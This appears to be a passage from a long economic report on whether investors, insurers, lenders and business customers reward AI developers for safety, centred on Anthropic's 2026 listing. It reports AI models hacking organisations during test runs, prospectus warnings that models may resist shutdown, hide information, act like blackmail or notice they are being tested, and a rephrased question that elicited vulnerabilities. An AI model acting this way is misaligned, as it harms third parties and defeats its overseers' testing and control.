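In September 2026 one Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). A 10% chance spread over ten years is about 1% a year, so investors who believed that figure might want about one percentage point more interest, because they would be less likely to live to spend their savings. But they would want it from supermarkets and governments as well as from Anthropic, so a careful AI developer would pay the same extra point as a reckless one.

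Investors also want to stay alive for reasons other than money, but an investor who gives up a profitable share bears the entire loss and barely changes anyone's chance of survival.

Markets can still respond to a smaller disaster that leaves investors alive and the company liable. Trout suggests that preventing such disasters would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

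### Owners who also own the victims

In the examples so far, the developer's owners and its victims were different people. Large pension and index funds, sometimes called universal owners, hold shares in almost every listed company, so a harm that one company passes on to others may also affect the funds.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of the $1.5 trillion developer and 5% of every other company, and that $3 trillion of the $5 trillion harm would fall on those other companies. Suppose also that the developer could pay out its entire value to the victims in proportion to their losses. The other companies would recover $0.9 trillion, leaving them with a loss of $2.1 trillion. Including the developer's $1.5 trillion, the fund's companies would lose $3.6 trillion. Cutting the probability of the harm by one percentage point would reduce their expected loss by $36 billion, and the fund's 5% share of that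 is $1.8 billion. Its share of the $20 billion cost is $1 billion, so it would favour the safety measure that an investor who owned only the developer would reject.

A universal owner also has less reason to want developers to race. If one developer delays a release and loses customers to a competitor, the fund probably owns part of the competitor too. If an accident at one developer led to restrictions on all of them, the fund would lose money on each.

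Evidence on pollution only partly supports this argument. In the pension fund study by Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu, ownership by green funds reduced emissions but ownership by other funds did not, even though those funds also invested widely. The owners' aims seem to have mattered more than how many companies they owned.

The fund would support the safety measure only if the harm also reached companies it owns. If all $5 trillion of harm fell on people who own no shares, the fund would gain only $0.75 billion from the measure and would vote against it. The fund may also own chipmakers and software companies that profit when AI advances quickly. Voting may achieve little anyway. At Anthropic, for example, the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

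### How insurance would put a price on harm

The AI risk bonds discussed earlier would set aside investors' money for victims. Liability insurance is a more familiar way to fund compensation. The insurer charges a company a regular premium and pays the damages the company owes to others.

Before an insurer sells a policy, it estimates how likely a claim is and how large it could be. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, the expected claim is $20 million a year. The insurer adds its costs and a margin for uncertainty to set the premium. If better testing halves the chance of the accident, the expected claim falls by $10 million a year, which can lower the developer's premium. Managers often stay only a few years and may ignore a disaster that will probably happen after they leave, but they have to pay this year's premium.

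Insurers can also inspect a company, require precautions before covering it, and make it pay the first part of any loss. For example, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants regularly, and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

Companies have too little reason to buy this insurance for themselves. If the $1.5 trillion developer insured against the full $5 trillion, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell shows that a company indifferent to risk would buy no insurance, and that one that dislikes risk would buy it only if its assets were large enough compared with the harm.

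Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If an insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators, it can't reward better training with a lower premium. The utility then has less reason to train them well, because the insurer would pay for an accident.

### What insurers exclude in 2026

Many business insurance policies predate generative AI and do not mention it, so they probably cover losses from it by default. But in 2026, more than 60 insurers asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from future policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could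 let it refuse a claim because somebody alleged that AI was involved. In July, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. It notes that few are in use so far. AIG, for example, has permission to exclude generative AI but has said it has no current plans to do so.

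These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that must cover its own losses has more reason to choose a safe model, but it may recover little from the developer if the model fails. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately covers some intellectual property claims. So a developer may pay very little even when its model harms paying customers.

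Developers' own insurance is also small compared with the claims they face. CSIS cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says the figure is disputed. Anthropic's settlement with authors cost five times that amount. Both companies considered using investors' money to pay claims. Trout expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave many of the worst harms that AI could cause uninsured under those policies.

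Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering AI because they can't easily see how a business uses it or whether its controls work. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones, and losses vary widely. A wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while criminals used AI-generated fakes of executives to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

One flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of businesses at once. Specialist insurers now sell AI policies that pay up to $25 million or $50 million. If one flaw led to full payment on 10,000 $25 million policies, insurers would owe $250 billion. That is almost a quarter of the $1.1 trillion in surplus capital that Trout reports for all US property and casualty insurers.

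Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its insurance may not be enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity or expertise" for a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that this warning includes harm from other people's misuse of its models and from the models' own behaviour. The company says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings fit what insurers are doing, although companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

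The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of a harm that may go uncompensated. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full record of what OpenAI's models did and for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its report. Insurance might not cover such harms. Some policies cover the actions of a "user", and an AI agent acting on its own may not count if "user" means an employee or contractor.

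### When insurance makes companies safer

Trout, who works for the AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. The company did not fund the research, but it would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

Insurers can improve safety most where other pressures on companies are weakest. Customers already punish a company for selling them something dangerous, so insurers can make the most difference with rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. Research on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made companies safer, while insurance against small, frequent pollution did little to reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

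To succeed, insurers also need a reason to investigate. Trout expects them to study a few large policies much more closely than many small ones. The best results have usually come from mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) and from insurers that specialise in one industry. Clear liability rules help too, because without them an insurer may find it cheaper to help a client avoid blame than to prevent the accident.

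Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers may not push AI developers to reduce risk. CSIS cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently. Insurance also does less to prevent harms that take a long time to appear. Asbestos claims arrived decades after exposure, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

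### The case for making cover compulsory

Trout proposes that governments require developers to buy enough cover, because developers have little reason to buy it and insurers don't want to sell it. A law that made many businesses buy about $100 million of cover each, with the usual exclusions, would achieve little. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies that they own and that cover only them.

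Trout would instead apply the requirement only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Captive insurers would not qualify. Insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much larger than $500 million, so governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual. If the developers did not form one, governments could force insurers to offer the cover through a joint pool. The nuclear industry has used both kinds of arrangement.

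The requirement would do little about the judgment-proof problem. A $2 billion policy covers 0.04% of a $5 trillion harm, and Anthropic already has many times $2 billion in cash. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, so halving the premium would save a developer $100 million, which is very little compared with Anthropic's planned spending on data centres and chips. Most of the requirement's benefit would have to come from inspections, required precautions and shared safety research.

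That benefit depends on what insurers can observe. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when they cannot. Insurers often can't observe them now. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, and according to an industry analysis cited by CSIS, insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk" when they cannot examine such models. A mutual might do better, because developers could lend it engineers. Developers would also have a reason to watch each other, since they would share the cost of accidents.

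CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This would help victims, but developers might do less to reduce risk if they expected taxpayers to cover the worst outcomes. Trout notes that the nuclear and terrorism programmes charged roughly flat rates whatever the risk, and that the terrorism programme collects money only after an attack. If an AI backstop did the same, a careless developer would pay about the same as a careful one for cover against the largest disasters.

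## What investors in AI developers have rewarded so far

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the largest test so far of whether investors will pay more for a developer with a reputation for safety. It raised more money than any previous listing, and Anthropic was unusually frank in the prospectus about what could go wrong.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26. Risks to the business take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A long list of risks also helps protect Anthropic from lawsuits, so the difference doesn't make it the riskier company.

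Some of Anthropic's risks are unusual, though. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which the company warned that its models might resist shutdown, hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. Some abilities may be discovered only after release. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". An investor who has only the prospectus is unlikely to assess the models better than Anthropic can.

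The prospectus also says that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt Anthropic, however careful it had been.

Anthropic also presented safety as an asset. In the draft, it said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that it listed among its advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". But the draft did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Wang and Soni could report only that, according to a figure Anthropic had released separately, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in one sample week in July.

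The draft also tied revenue to a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, so delaying a release for safety reasons could reduce Anthropic's sales. Zvi concluded from the full prospectus that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A company selling shares would have good reason to advertise such sacrifices if investors paid extra for caution, so playing them down suggests that Anthropic expected many investors not to pay extra.

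### The sale and the share price

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and investors asked for several times that number. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Selling shareholders received about $2 billion of that, and the company received the rest, before fees. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement. The banks running the listing had an option on another 147 million shares. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) puts the total raised in the listing at about $93.5 billion, which implies that the banks used the whole option.

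A higher share price makes capital cheaper for a company selling shares. At $74, the middle of the original price range, Anthropic would have had to issue 12% more shares to raise the same amount. Investors therefore gave it cheap capital, but it is hard to say why.

Growth is the most obvious candidate for what investors have rewarded. Fiegerman, Metz and Torrence reported in Bloomberg in February 2026 that Anthropic had annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) of $14 billion and a valuation of $380 billion, or 27 times revenue. By the end of October, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 18.5 times revenue. Growth therefore accounts for more than the whole rise in Anthropic's value, because investors paid less for each dollar of sales than they had in February. They may have expected slower growth or seen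 more danger, but the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

Scarcity probably helped as well. Investors who wanted shares in a company devoted to frontier AI had no other choice on the stock market, because OpenAI had not listed and SpaceX had rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI. Baillie Gifford, a fund manager, invested about $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing. Peter Singlehurst of the firm explained the investment by saying that most of the value would go to whoever is at the frontier. That is a reason to back the most capable developer, whether or not it is the safest.

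A reputation for safety could still have raised the price by attracting customers and staff. Measuring that effect would require a second company with the same growth and scarcity but a worse reputation, and none exists.

### How investors reacted to the break-ins

Investors had plenty of reasons to worry in the months before the listing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Google said on September 18 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. It disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

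Anthropic's prospectus cites the recent incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Buyers of its shares therefore knew about the incidents, but still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May.

The break-ins may have lowered the price of Anthropic's shares, which might otherwise have sold for $90. Anthropic had no public share price in July, so there was no same-day market reaction to measure. Several large developers had similar incidents within weeks, so investors alarmed by Anthropic's had few obviously safer places to move their money. The incidents therefore don't show whether investors would leave a careless developer for a careful one.

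Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave an early indication of how investors would react to slower growth at Anthropic. When the company reported slower growth for the third quarter, Zvi estimated from these markets that its expected value fell by about 4%.

The stock market first had a chance to react to a costly safety decision on November 30, when Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Dario Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

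Two other pieces of news could explain the jump, even though it looks like a reward for caution. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites an analyst's higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and the news that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its main indexes, which meant funds that track those indexes would have to buy them. MarketBeat counted the delay as bad news.

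The price was also swinging widely for reasons unrelated to safety. It opened at $111.50 on November 19, later fell as low as $73.85, and closed at about $121 on December 3. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026) links the recovery to a rally in AI shares after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. At most, the jump on November 30 shows that a six-week delay did not frighten investors enough to outweigh the good news. That is still useful to a developer's managers, who might otherwise assume that any delay would sink the shares.

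### Raising money during a scandal

xAI has had less of a safety reputation to protect. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. In early January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries demanded explanations. On January 6, in the middle of that scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, which was $5 billion more than its target.

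The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the images spread, so the funding round is weak evidence of how they judged the images. But they had known about the Hitler posts for six months and still put in more than xAI had asked for. SpaceX then bought xAI in February and went public in June. As with Anthropic, nobody can tell how much more the investors would have invested without the scandals. But another developer watching xAI raise this money would not have concluded that it needed to avoid scandals to get funding.

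### What lenders look at

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to fear an accident, because if a developer does very well, shareholders collect the profits while lenders get only the agreed interest. A reward for lower risk should therefore be easier to find in the price of debt.

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and lower grades are speculative, or "junk". Many pension funds and insurers face strict limits on buying junk bonds. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the investment-grade corporate bond market at $8.6 trillion and the US junk market at about $1.7 trillion. A company that moves up to investment grade therefore gains access to far more money.

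In June 2026 Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the three largest agencies, had not published ratings by the time of the listing. Bond fund managers expected them to rate Anthropic in the BB range too, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). SpaceX already had investment-grade ratings from all three, two or three steps above Anthropic's BB+.

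These grades are the reverse of what the developers' reputations for safety would predict, but the two businesses are very different. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that SpaceX was losing money but had $94 billion in cash against $66 billion in liabilities. Anthropic had more cash and little debt, but by November it had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its income also depended on a single line of business, whereas SpaceX can fall back on rockets and satellites if xAI fails.

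The agencies' explanations are also about money. KBRA's guide to lending against AI computing (2026) lists factors such as how durable the cash flow is, what power costs, how quickly the chips become outdated and how much depends on a few counterparties. S&P's analysts, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), worry that spending keeps rising faster than they expected, that financing is becoming less transparent, and that returns will take years. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade bonds at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) that Anthropic's rating would depend on its spending commitments, its short history and its "circular" dealings with suppliers that also invest in it. None of these explanations mentions how safe the models are.

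Safety could still affect a rating indirectly. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took both offline. An order like that cuts the cash available to repay lenders. If careful testing made such orders less likely, a rating agency would have a reason to rate the developer higher, but only if it could see the testing. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that KBRA had too little data even for a full model of the company's finances and relied on a scoring system.

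In September a group of banks agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion whenever it needs the money. Anthropic would pay 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate with a BBB− credit rating, and 0.75 points with an A rating, which would save it $75 million a year if it borrowed the full amount. Lenders could offer a similar discount to a developer that passed an independent safety audit, much as some lenders already charge less to companies that meet emissions targets.

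### How a guarantee weakens the reward

Much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips relies on a guarantee from Broadcom rather than on Anthropic's credit. In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion through a company created to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments are meant to repay the loans. Broadcom has promised to protect the senior lenders, who are repaid first, if the equipment loses value. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* puts the guaranteed senior loans at more than $42 billion. Another $18 billion of junior debt has no such guarantee and depends on Anthropic's payments.

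Suppose an accident led governments to shut down Anthropic's models soon after the equipment arrived, and Anthropic stopped paying. If the equipment then sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders the remaining $22 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. The senior lenders would lose money only if Broadcom failed too, so they have good reason to study Broadcom's finances but little reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models.

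An earlier deal of about $35 billion shows how much this affects the price. While the parties were arranging it, Semafor reported interest of 4.75% to 5% on the $31 billion that Broadcom was backing, and 8.75% to 9% on the $4.6 billion that rested on Anthropic alone. CoinGape later reported rates of 5.75% and 8.5%. Part of the gap would exist without Broadcom, because junior lenders take losses first. Even so, the smaller gap of 2.75 percentage points, from CoinGape's figures, is worth about $850 million a year on $31 billion. That gap is also more than 600 times the 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen estimated for the effect of ethical investors.

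The guarantee also reduces what a developer can gain by becoming safer. If lower risk cut interest rates by one percentage point, it would save $630 million a year if the cut applied to all $63 billion of debt, but $180 million if it applied only to the $18 billion of junior debt.

Broadcom now carries most of the risk. It could in principle demand precautions from Anthropic in return, as an insurer would, but it also sells the chips, so it earns more when Anthropic expands quickly. The junior lenders have a clearer interest in Anthropic's conduct. Funds managed by Blackstone hold $9 billion of the junior debt in the larger deal, at a yield of more than 10%.

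Google has given similar support to TeraWulf and Cipher, two former bitcoin miners that now build AI infrastructure. Semafor compares this support to the guarantees of the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which backed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When the insurers got into trouble, every bond they insured lost its high rating. An accident at one AI developer could spread losses in the same way if it hurt a guarantor that also backed other borrowers.

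### When investors set conditions

Investors have used their power over a developer's governance most openly at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board, which had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable stakes, pressed for his return. He was back five days later, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about any particular danger, but it showed that a board legally free to ignore investors might not be able to in practice.

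Investors later wrote their demands into contracts. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for the money back if it did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but could cut its own contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint its directors.

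These conditions protected the investors' returns, which the old structure had capped. The safety commitments in the restructuring came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed it. So investors were able to make a frontier developer change its governance, and they used that power to ask for a better claim on its profits.

OpenAI's delayed listing might suggest that stock market investors do not reliably reward caution. On September 11, 2026, Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. If stock market investors reliably rewarded caution, a developer planning to be cautious would have less reason to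 avoid them.

But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. The New York Times had reported in June that it was leaning towards going public in 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had tumbled after an early jump. In August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, though possibly sooner. She added that the $122 billion it raised in March "gives us flexibility", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). OpenAI may have decided to wait because of safety, or it may have almost decided already and cited safety as a better explanation. Either way, it could afford to wait because private investors had already given it so much money.

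### Whether shareholders can make Anthropic listen

Anthropic designed its share structure to limit investors' influence. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote them. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints four of the seven directors through a special share that gives its trustees no financial stake.

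WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* explains that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks the founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust in a dispute over, say, whether to delay a model for more tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so they would lose money if a delay hurt the share price. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, so they would personally lose less.

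Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it warns in its prospectus that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests and lower the value of their shares. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the structure could make some investors discount the stock. If they did, the price still rose above its original range.

Some of Anthropic's earlier backers have gone along with decisions they disliked. In February 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, several investors told Fiegerman and colleagues that Amodei's firm control had led many venture capitalists to "bite their tongues". These venture capitalists also did not want to damage one of their best investments. Others supported the company, and some pointed out that the government brought in very little revenue. The unhappy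 investors thought Anthropic was giving up too much for its principles, so their silence made it easier for the company to keep its limits.

The same insulation from shareholders can protect a careless company. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Limiting shareholders' power makes a developer safer only if the people in control are more cautious than the shareholders would be.

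Large American shareholders have rarely voted for more oversight of AI. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examined 15 shareholder proposals for more oversight or disclosure of AI at US companies, mostly Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The proposals won 30% support on average, almost twice as much as environmental and social proposals in general. But BlackRock supported only one of the 15, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. European fund managers supported 77% of the proposals on average. If 30% of the votes outside the founders' control backed such a proposal at Anthropic, it would receive about 15% of the total vote.

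Investors cannot always sell their shares either. Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, publicly asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security. Anthropic went ahead. The funds had about $7 million of their $330 billion exposed to Anthropic at the time, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that they would automatically buy more, and so help finance the company, because they track an index that it would join.

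Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took the finding to the White House. The government then issued its order against the two models. Amazon may have acted out of real concern, but it also sells competing models, and Anthropic called the flaw minor. If the reports are right, the episode restricted Anthropic's models more than any shareholder vote has, without Amazon needing to sell any shares.

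Investors have the most influence over a developer when it needs new money. Anthropic has enough cash for now. It had about $96 billion before counting the proceeds of the listing, and nearly $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due over the next 12 months. But it has promised to spend about $450 billion by the end of 2030. Unless its profits grow fast enough to cover that, it will have to raise more money from lenders and shareholders, who could then ask for conditions, as OpenAI's investors did.

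## When business customers pay for safer models

A company that uses an AI model bears the losses from many of the model's mistakes, so it has a more immediate reason than most investors to care how the model behaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that expects to lose $200,000 a year from such advice should be willing to pay up to $200,000 a year more for a model that never gives it. The developer can then recover its safety spending through a higher price, even if nobody sues it.

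### How the buyer's losses reach the developer

Tsoy works out how strong this incentive is when one developer (the provider) sells access to its model to several competing firms. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm separately.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
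4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost of producing one unit of its product is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ is the size of the accident losses that training can remove, and $N$ is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly accidents become rarer as data grows. If it is 1, doubling the data halves the losses. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline with more training data.

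The provider's data helps every firm, but it is less useful to each of them than data from the firm's own work. So if the provider trains on $n$ examples and the firm adds $k$ of its own, $N = k + n^{\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The firm adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of data and $A$ is how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises by one dollar. If the provider's training already gives the firm $N^*$ or more, the firm adds nothing.

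The fee covers the provider's cost of running the model, plus a share $\phi$ of what the firm gains by using it. A safer model increases that gain, so the provider can charge more, but it receives only the share $\phi$ of the increase.

### Ten competing firms

Suppose ten firms sell products that are similar but not identical (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), and $\beta$ is 1. Accidents reduce each firm's profit by $4 million divided by $N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in thousands. Every thousand examples costs $10,000.

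| Examples per firm | Accident losses | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 40,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Each firm chooses 20,000 examples. Under Tsoy's formulas, three-quarters of what a firm gains from having fewer accidents comes out of its rivals' profits, because lower costs let it take their customers. The ten firms as a group would do best with 10,000 examples each. If they all stopped there, each would be $50,000 better off, but a firm that stopped alone would lose $100,000. Competition therefore makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

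That may still be about right for everyone else. The best amount is about 19,400 examples when the benefit to the firms' customers from cheaper and more plentiful products is included. This leaves out the harm that accidents do to those customers. If accidents did them as much uncompensated harm as they directly cost the firms, and enough training could remove all of that harm, an extension of Tsoy's model would put the best amount at about 26,500. So competition pushes firms towards more safety, but not far enough if other people bear much of the harm.

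Suppose the provider pays $5,000 per thousand examples, charges a flat fee and gets half of each firm's gain. If $\rho$ is also one half, the provider will train on 25,000 examples, which are worth 5,000 of a firm's own, and each firm will add 15,000 of its own. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 would cost the provider $375,000 and save each firm another $50,000, or $500,000 in total. The provider would receive only half of that, $250,000, so it stops at 25,000. The firms would gain by paying for the extra training together, but each negotiates alone.

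In this example the provider's choice wastes money without making anyone less safe, because each firm tops up its training to 20,000 examples. In practice, however, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own data. If the ten firms did no training, the provider would increase its own to about 159,000 examples. But those would be worth only 12,600 of a firm's own, and each firm's accident losses would rise from $200,000 to about $317,000. The best amount of training by the provider, counting the benefit to the firms' customers, would be about 241,000 examples.

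The provider also invests less when its bargaining position is weaker. If its share of the gain fell from half to a quarter, it would train on 6,250 examples instead of 25,000. This could affect Anthropic, which depended heavily on two customers in 2025, although customers that large can also insist on particular safeguards. Charging for each token (a small piece of text) instead of a flat fee would also reduce the training, to about 16,500 examples, because it would discourage firms from using the model and leave less gain to share.

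More competition between the firms does not always help. If more firms divide the same market, each earns less and has less reason to pay for its own training. A provider with more customers can spread the cost of its training across them.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy deliberately models minor errors, not catastrophes. The formula for $c$ suits mistakes, such as insults or bad advice, that are common enough to become steadily rarer with more data. A firm's willingness to pay would not reflect the full harm from a catastrophe, because the firm can't lose more than it is worth. Tsoy also assumes that AI saves firms modest amounts and does not let one firm drive the others out of business.

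The main version has only one provider, so it cannot show a careful developer taking customers from a careless one. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, in which firms can threaten to go elsewhere. Fees fall, but the amount of safety training stays the same if switching is difficult. If switching were easy, competition would eliminate everything the providers earned from the firms. In the simplest form of this extension, firms are matched with providers at random, so a safer provider can charge more but does not win more contracts.

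Firms in the model also know how much safety training the provider has done before they agree on a fee. Real buyers often can't find out, which would weaken the incentive even for minor errors.

### Who pays when the model fails

Buyers sometimes ask for an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will pay for certain losses. In another extension, Tsoy finds that moving existing losses from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, so the provider takes no more care than before. The provider charges more to cover the losses, and the firms accept the higher fee because they no longer bear those losses themselves.

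This result depends on both the developer and the buyer knowing the risk. If the buyer can't judge the model, a developer's willingness to cover losses is useful evidence that the model is reliable, because the promise would be expensive if it weren't. Most business customers get little such evidence from standard contracts. OpenAI's, for example, usually limits claims to a year's fees.

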